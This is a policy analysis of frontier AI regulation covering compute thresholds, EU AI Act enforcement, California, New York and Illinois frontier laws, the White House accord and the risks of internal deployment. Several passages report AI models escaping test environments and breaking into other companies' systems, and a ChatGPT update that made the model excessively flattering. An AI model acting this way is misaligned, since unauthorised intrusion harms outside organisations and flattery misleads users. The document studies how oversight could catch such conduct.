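California's SB 1047 shows how a compute threshold can become the main objection to a bill. The bill, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have covered models that cost over $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's compute threshold. Their developers would have needed a safety plan, outside audits and the ability to shut the model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, arguing that smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous, which is an objection to the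 choice of model trigger. He also objected that the bill ignored whether people would use a system in a high-risk setting, which is the case for regulating applications.

Newsom's first complaint had some support from two reasoning models, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, which OpenAI had released in early versions on 12 September. On a difficult high-school mathematics competition, o1-mini scored 70.0% and o1-preview 44.6%. OpenAI has not published how much computation it used to train either model. If o1-mini used less, as it probably did, ranking the two by training computation would have placed the better model at mathematics second.

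But o1-mini knew less about the world and did worse on questions outside science and technology. Training computation may be a better guide to the breadth of a model's knowledge than to its strength at one skill. That would make training computation less useful for the gap argument, in which a single skill such as writing exploits can matter to every sector at once.

DeepSeek's R1 is a cleaner example because DeepSeek published the figures needed to estimate its training compute. V3, the model R1 was built on, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The additional training for R1 would have added little to that. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that R1 performed about as well as o1 in mathematics and programming, yet its training compute was about a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the SB 1047 threshold.

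A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months. If that pace continued after legislators adopted the Act in June 2024, performance that took 10²⁵ FLOP then would take about 7 × 10²³ by December 2026, well below the threshold. The largest companies also train with more computation each year, so the threshold covers more models that are no longer at the frontier. Raising it would relieve the developers of those models but miss more models like R1.

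Supporters of compute thresholds accept much of this. AI governance researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators should use compute as a first filter to decide which models to examine more closely, then base stricter duties on the results. Developers know how much compute a model will use before they train it. Compute thresholds also keep the advantages Caputo described, since outsiders can see large training runs and small companies are exempt. No other obvious measure has all of these advantages.

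That is a good answer to the complaint that the threshold covers harmless models, since an unnecessary review is a fairly small burden for a large company. It is less helpful for dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody reviews them unless another rule applies. The EU has two such rules. First, smaller versions of a larger model can inherit its status, according to Technology's Legal Edge, so a company can't escape all the model rules by releasing a compressed version. Second, the Commission can designate any general-purpose model whose abilities match those of the largest models.

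Designation would have worked reasonably well for R1, which anyone could download and test. It works less well for an ability nobody has thought to measure, because the Commission would need some evidence of the ability before it could require the provider to look for it.

Downloads cause a separate problem that no compute threshold would solve. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, points out that when Italy banned DeepSeek's app in early 2025, people could still download the model from Hugging Face, an American platform that hosts AI models. CEPS considers the Act's wording mostly adequate and suggests giving duties to the platforms that distribute model files. Such duties might slow the spread of a dangerous model, but not once people had copied it to their own computers.

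### Other thresholds

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, compares four kinds of threshold. They differ in what they measure and in how early a regulator could use them:

| Threshold based on | Example | Earliest point of use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | Before training | A small company can build a powerful model |
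| Cost | Training computation | Before training | Cheap improvements can be large ones |
| The model | Results on tests of dangerous abilities | After training, before release | Somebody has to choose the tests |
| Impact | Number of commercial users | After release | People already depend on the model |

The California report finds general measures of a developer's size mostly undesirable. Among measures of cost, it favors computation but recommends combining it with another measure for most purposes. It describes test results and downstream impact as promising but hard to use in practice. It also says governments should be able to replace a measure as well as change its threshold.

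Test results are closest to what regulators want to know. A threshold based on them would have covered Mythos Preview, since Anthropic and AISI both measured its ability to attack software. But it would also give developers a reason to test less or to stop just short of the threshold, unless an earlier trigger made testing compulsory.

The number of users is a poor warning of a new ability, but it does address the problem of ten sectors depending on one model. Users are easy to count when a company sells access to its model and much harder to count when people download the weights.

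The thresholds also work better in sequence. Computation could trigger a duty to test, dangerous test results could trigger stronger safeguards, and wide use could trigger a duty to keep the service reliable. The EU's regime contains versions of the first two and treats reach as a reason for designation, but what these provisions can achieve depends on enforcement.

### Enforcement since August 2026

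The duties on model providers began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. In the meantime, it planned to rely on alerts from its scientific advisers, according to *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, carry out its own evaluations and request access to models (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In September, after OpenAI agents had escaped a test and broken into another company's systems, a Commission spokesman said that "in extreme cases" the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

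The office also has new ways to learn about problems. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a confidential tool for whistleblowers and a channel for companies that build on general-purpose models to report suppliers they suspect of breaking the rules. In the earlier example of the hospital whose assistant obeyed text hidden in a letter, the company that built the assistant could use the second channel, but the hospital, as a customer, could not.

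The AI Office has a small staff for such large powers. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told a member of the European Parliament in June that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit. In July, Stan put the evaluation team at 36. The Scientific Panel and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, can help, but the AI Office may have to examine many models from several companies at once.

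The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their Article 55 duties. The Commission did not name the recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports Virkkunen as saying that the Commission left out some developers because it was already in close contact with them.

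OpenAI and Anthropic came under closer examination after their models broke into outside systems during tests that summer. Both had handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews. Virkkunen said publicly that the requests concerned security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

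By November the Commission's questions had become more specific. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the two companies had since changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about signs that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. That question concerns a possible future change in what models can do, and no rule on applications would have given the Commission a reason to ask it.

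Formal investigations may follow. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that, according to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission was preparing in early December to open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers what happens during a developer's own research.

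So far the powers have produced questions and answers, but no published finding or fine.

### Would the rules reveal an unexpected ability?

One clear advantage of a compute threshold over a list of uses is that it applies before anyone knows what the model can do. The provider of a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP has to look for systemic risks even if nobody has thought of an application for the model. The provider's chance of finding a new ability then depends on where it looks.

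The code of practice names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits falls under cyberattacks. A provider following the code would have tested for this ability whether or not it came as a surprise, because legislators and experts had foreseen the danger years earlier, though not when it would arrive.

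People's reliance on ChatGPT for emotional support is a harder case for the code. If the code had fully applied to OpenAI in April 2025, when an update made the model excessively flattering, tests for weapons, hacking and loss of control would have shown nothing unusual. A test for manipulation might have, but it would more likely have measured whether the model could deliberately change someone's beliefs than whether a lonely person would come to depend on its praise. The resulting documents could have been complete and accurate without mentioning the problem.

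The code requires companies to look beyond the four named risks, and their evaluations must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. This answers the criticism that the rules only document known dangers, but its value depends on how much effort companies put into the testing. A few dozen testers with a month to explore will miss things that hundreds of millions of users find in a week, and a company has little commercial reason to keep looking once its model has passed the named tests.

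Independent checking would help. In November, several civil-society groups and researchers complained in an open letter to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. Uuk reports that the letter urged the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about training computation and test results. CEPS similarly wants the AI Office to be able to test cyber abilities itself. Verification would catch a false or careless report, but the office's staff would need time for open-ended experiments with the model to catch an ability that the provider had honestly missed.

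After release, providers must report serious incidents, so the office may learn of a new ability once it has hurt someone. But Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that although OpenAI had to report the break-in at Hugging Face, similar incidents in future may fall outside the duty.

### Whether the rules reached Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, when the EU's duties on model providers already applied but the Commission could not yet enforce them. CMS had little doubt that the systemic-risk rules were written for this kind of model. The harder legal question was whether Anthropic had placed it on the EU market.

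The model rules apply only to models on the EU market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes those still in research, development or prototyping. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to a selected group of mostly American organisations, and CMS thought the company could probably rely on this exclusion if it needed to. But some partners were using the model to protect real products, which looks less like research than a developer's own experiments do. No court has decided whether the exclusion covers such a release.

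In practice, the Commission had to ask Anthropic for access to Mythos. It tried for weeks without success, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, while OpenAI was sharing its own cyber model with the AI Office. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that a Commission spokesman said the EU would make sure to get access to Mythos if it needed to, once the enforcement powers began in August. By June, Anthropic had offered ENISA access. AISI had tested the model before its announcement, although it had no legal power over Anthropic.

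So the best-designed model rules in force did not produce the warning in April, partly because the Commission lacked the enforcement powers it has now. Anthropic's general release of Fable 5 in June also made the market question easier for later models of the same class. If a provider offers such a model in the EU today, the AI Office can demand its test results and examine the model.

Models that their developers never sell in Europe are still a difficulty. CMS could not say whether the Act would cover a model that Europeans were blocked from using but that someone used to attack European software. A hospital in Lyon would need the same warning whether or not the model was sold in Europe, and the developer would have that information well before deciding where, or whether, to sell it.

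## Rules triggered by the developer, and models used before release

The EU's model rules depend on how much computation went into a model and on whether its developer puts it on the European market. Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025 that the law should instead cover companies based on how much they spend on developing advanced AI, and regulate their conduct as a whole, including what they do with models they never sell.

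### A trigger based on spending

Their sample wording defines a "covered frontier developer" as a company that spent more than $1 billion on covered AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. Covered research is work on models that learn from large, varied datasets and that the company expects to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks. The $1 billion figure is an illustration, and legislators could choose another sum or count only spending on computing.

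This trigger still contains a description of a model, so somebody has to decide which research is general enough to count. A company near the cutoff could also dispute how to count chips used for both research and serving customers. But a compute threshold raises harder questions, such as whether to include failed training runs, the computation used to generate synthetic training data, or learning that continues after release. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect the leading companies and their budgets to change more slowly than training methods.

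A company might try to stay below the threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that company, labour and banking law already have ways to treat related firms as one. They counted only five to ten American companies at the frontier, so a reorganisation meant to evade the rule would be easy to spot.

Under a spending trigger, nobody has to decide when a model counts as new. Developers constantly fine-tune models, combine them and connect them to tools, so a law that requires a report on each new model must specify which of these changes matter. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered company report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous propensity it has found in anything it is training, storing or deploying. It would report sooner if it made a decision likely to increase capability greatly. This duty would have covered the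 exploit-writing ability of Claude Mythos Preview before Anthropic decided whether to release the model.

### Banks, drugs and downloaded models

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. A bank provides its services continuously, and a failure in its procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Once a drug has left the factory, its maker usually can't make it riskier. American law therefore regulates many financial firms according to characteristics such as size, but generally regulates drugs product by product.

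ChatGPT fits the comparison with banks well, because the April 2025 update that made it more flattering changed the product for people who had simply kept using it. A model with published weights is more like the drug, because its developer cannot change the copies other people hold.

Product rules can also apply long before sale. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) point out that drug companies must give the American regulator their trial plans and results before and during testing. Legislators could require the same for AI models without using a developer trigger. Bank supervision goes well beyond disclosure, since examiners can inspect a bank's records and procedures. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict AI supervision should be, with options ranging from transparency reports to the constant government inspection that nuclear plants face.

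### Risks that belong to the company

Some dangers would not show up in any test of a model. A foreign government might steal an unpublished training method and use it to build its own models. An employee might sabotage the system that monitors a developer's models, or managers might quietly abolish an internal check on risky decisions.

Other dangers come from combining models. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a capable agent that contains no secret information about biological weapons and a much weaker model that does. Combining the two could create serious risks, even if each seemed acceptable alone. Dozens of small models running in parallel might also match one large model, even though none of them reaches a compute threshold.

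These examples are good reasons to make duties company-wide, but weaker reasons to trigger those duties by spending, because a statute triggered by one large training run could impose the same duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe this hybrid, and American states have chosen something close to it.

### Three state laws with a double trigger

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all use two triggers, one based on the model and one on its developer. Under California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ operations. If it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties. New York adopted the same thresholds, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes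 RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the definitions in all three laws are nearly identical.

A large frontier developer in any of these states must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and then follow it. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it deploys a new frontier model. The laws differ more in their deadlines and enforcement:

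| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
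| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year, from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The source for the Illinois deadlines and penalties is a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call the yearly audit a significant step beyond the other two laws. The audit is one of the duties that start only in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process and give monthly updates to the employees who use it.

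The state penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with $10 billion in revenue would risk $1 million for a first violation in any of the three states, or 0.01% of its revenue. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of revenue would be $300 million.

Whether a company is covered can depend heavily on the choice of trigger. Four invented companies show how:

| Company | Largest training run | Yearly revenue | Yearly research spending | State laws | $1 billion research trigger |
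|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established developer | 3 × 10²⁶ | $10 billion | $8 billion | All duties | Covered |
| New developer with no product | 3 × 10²⁶ | None | $2 billion | Lighter duties | Covered |
| Developer of many small models | 5 × 10²⁵ | $5 billion | $3 billion | Not covered | Covered |
| Efficient developer | 5 × 10²⁴ | $700 million | $400 million | Not covered | Not covered |

A company with no product is the most awkward case for the state laws. If it uses its models only internally, it may have no revenue, which would exempt it from the duties on internal use. It would still have to report critical safety incidents in California, but SB 53's penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. A trigger based on spending would suit this company better. Neither the state laws nor a spending trigger would cover an efficient developer, which might be able to build a model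 like DeepSeek's R1.

In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey compares the three laws and considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. It was also the politically feasible option. CSIS found that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. OpenAI has endorsed the states' approach as the basis for a de facto national standard.

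### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). The accord applies to companies that sign it, regardless of their size or models.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor should check it again. An independent board committee should receive the results and see that problems get fixed.

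Signatories had no deadlines until December. They have now agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to hold the first board committee meeting by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

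The accord covers training, which happens before most legal duties begin. But the findings go to a company's own board, and the accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Its text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

### Harm before anyone has an application

In 2026, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all disclosed that models under test had reached beyond their test environments. In Anthropic's four cases, Claude models got onto the internet and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that Meta was the third major developer to disclose that a model had breached another company during safety testing.

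The developers' own tests caused the harm. No deployer had used these models in hiring, lending or health care, so a rule limited to listed applications would not have applied. A rule that took effect only when the developers sold a model would not have covered an unreleased one either.

A developer may test an unreleased model for only days but can use it for its own work for months. Kwon and Casper call such use internal deployment and explain why it can be riskier than release. Employees often use "helpful-only" versions, which developers design to comply with any request. A model may have access to private code, permission to start training runs and control over other AI systems. Outsiders can't test the model or complain about its behaviour, because they don't know it exists.

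Internal models also change continuously. A company might assess one in January, train it on the company's code throughout February and connect it to several other systems by March. If the company treats each change as minor, it may never decide that the changes together require a new assessment.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act address internal use more directly than the other regimes Kwon and Casper studied. Under both, a large developer's framework must cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Every three months, the company must also send the state a summary of its assessments of those risks. Illinois's framework requirement also covers internal use, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

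Some abilities can grow substantially in three months. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, it grows by about 56% between quarterly summaries and nearly sixfold between yearly audits. SB 53 also allows the company to specify another "reasonable schedule", which could be longer than three months.

Kwon and Casper identify further weaknesses. Both laws require a framework to explain how the company reviews its safety assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. The state receives summaries without the underlying test data and has no independent way to check them. A company must publish reports only when it makes a model available to an outside party. A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would give regulators access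 to code and model weights on request, but its ban on non-compliant deployment would not apply to a model that never leaves the company.

SB 53 would probably not have required reports on intrusions like those in 2026 either. Its definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An incident can also qualify if a model deceives its developer, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. If a model broke into a company's systems but hurt and deceived nobody, the incident would not meet the definition. This is a serious limitation, since the main value of an early report is that it comes before a disaster.

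### Internal use under the EU Act

Europe's position on internal use is less certain. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) offers four readings under which the Act could apply:

- A developer puts a system into service for its own use in the EU.
- It makes a system available for business use on the EU market, including in its own business.
- Staff based in the EU use the system.
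- Staff outside the EU use it, but people in the EU use its output.

General-purpose models are harder to cover than systems, because the Act refers to placing a model on the market and does not separately mention putting one into service. Apollo Research argues that developers normally build an internal model into a system before they use it, and that recital 97 then treats the model as placed on the market. It also reads the research exception narrowly, as covering only models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research, so research aimed at improving a product would not qualify.

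Kwon and Casper are less confident about where research ends. When a company uses a model to help design its successor, it is doing practical work and research at the same time. The EU's code of practice calls for companies to assess risks throughout a model's life, but they set their own levels of acceptable risk. They have to give the AI Office a detailed report on a model only when they place it on the market.

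Even Apollo Research's reading leaves out testing before any deployment, when some of the intrusions may have occurred. It would also leave out a model that an American company used only in California and whose results nobody in Europe used, even if the model could attack European software.

### Who would pass on the warning

SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic tested Mythos Preview in early 2026. If the model was above the compute threshold, Anthropic had to publish a risk summary by the time it deployed the model to outside partners. It announced the model that day, so the summary would have given banks no extra time. A confidential summary on internal use might have arrived earlier, depending on the reporting schedule.

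But a useful summary might not have reached other agencies. SB 53 lets Californian officials pass incident reports and employees' reports to the federal government and other state agencies, but that provision does not mention summaries on internal use. The law also requires the Office of Emergency Services to restrict access to those summaries. New York's law expressly allows its office to share such summaries with other government agencies. That office is part of the department that supervises New York's banks, so if a summary contained a warning about software flaws, it could reach a financial regulator quickly.

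### Small developers, foreign developers and downloads

The most common complaint about rules for large developers is that dangerous models can come from other developers. One example is the Chinese model that Cursor downloaded to build Composer 2. Training that model's predecessor, Kimi K2, took roughly a thirtieth of the state threshold of 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 counts both the original training and later modifications, but Cursor would have needed a very large amount of extra training to reach the threshold.

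A spending trigger might miss such companies too. DeepSeek put the chip rental for V3's final training at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research. The company would have had to spend nearly 180 times as much on covered research in a year to reach $1 billion. If a Chinese developer reached that threshold, an American state would still have trouble enforcing a fine or a demand for records.

Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that if dangerous abilities spread widely, rules on the largest developers will not be enough, and they write that they have no very good answer. They say strict controls on who may possess powerful models could threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They would invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, partly with the help of the most advanced models. California's legislators likewise acknowledged in SB 53 that models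 from smaller companies may later pose catastrophic risks and require more legislation. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions.

Rules on large developers can still be useful, because these companies tend to develop new abilities first. If rivals take 6 to 12 months to catch up, as Anthropic expected in June, a report from the first company could give hospitals and banks time to prepare for a downloadable model with the same abilities from another developer. The report wouldn't restrain that second developer, and the rules wouldn't help if a small company developed the abilities first.

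Howell (2026) argues in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* that managing risks in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing the risks of frontier models, and that developers should not have to manage risks alone. This is a good reason to keep sector rules, especially where companies use downloaded models. But the argument doesn't show how a sector regulator would learn about a new ability before people started to misuse it.

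### Disclosure and its limits

A developer can publish an excellent report and still release a dangerous model, because none of the three state laws requires government approval before release. SB 53 penalises a large developer that breaks its own framework, but the developer writes that framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Defenders of these laws present them as a way to gather evidence for stronger rules. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue that acting too early could entrench poor policies, while waiting could leave people exposed. They propose letting companies design their own safety practices and giving governments the means to check them. The checking is less developed, and they want California to strengthen independent evaluation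 and make sure it is told enough about serious incidents. Ball, who is now at OpenAI, advised on the report.

Disclosure can help more than this criticism suggests, as it did when the banks learned about Mythos Preview. A report would help much less if an ability spread before potential victims could repair anything.

The laws also focus on dangers that legislators have already named. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; models that evade control; and cyberattacks or serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal asks a model for an exploit and then carries out the attack, the attack might fall outside the last category because a human is directing it. The definition therefore may not cover one of the main dangers of Mythos Preview, even though it lists cyberattacks.

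People's emotional dependence on a chatbot fits the law even less well. It could harm far more than 50 people, but through millions of separate conversations, and the law requires a single incident. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a broader duty to report any major new capability, which might cover abilities that no legislator had thought of. The company would still have to notice the ability and consider it major.

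### The effect on large and small companies

High thresholds spare start-ups, which is one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's main reasons for preferring them. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that too broad a definition of the frontier would burden fairly harmless models. The covered companies can probably afford to file more reports, but different deadlines in three states add work without obviously making anyone safer. SB 53 partly addresses this by letting California accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule.

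Large companies may also gain from regulation if they help to write it. Nolan reports that critics worry private federal rules could give some companies a head start. The White House accord carries a similar risk because its six signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Published rules would let smaller companies see what they must do as they grow, but standards based on the practices of six very large companies could still be expensive to meet.

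### Registering models

In 2023, Gillian Hadfield (a legal scholar), Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar (then president of the Carnegie Endowment) and Tim O'Reilly (a technology publisher) proposed national registries of large AI models. Developers would give the government details such as a model's size, training methods and capabilities. Officials would then know which models exist, and something about the most advanced ones, before deciding on further rules to make them safe.

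The states have taken a small step towards this by registering developers. A large developer in New York must file a disclosure statement every two years with its name, addresses and, if it is privately held, its main owners. Illinois also requires a disclosure statement. Kwon and Casper note that regulators can learn from New York's filing whom to ask, but not which internal models the company has or what they can do.

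A model registry could supply some of that information if developers had to register each model when training began and update the entry when they started using it internally. The registry would bring back the problem of deciding when a modified model is a new one. A yearly list of everything a covered company was training or using would partly avoid that problem, though the list might soon be out of date. Foreign models would still be hard to cover, unless the law also required American companies to register any large model they downloaded and built into a product.

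Registration would have been a small burden for Anthropic in early 2026, and officials would have learned from an entry for Mythos Preview that a large new model existed. The entry would have included the model's ability to write exploits only after Anthropic had tested for that ability and added it.
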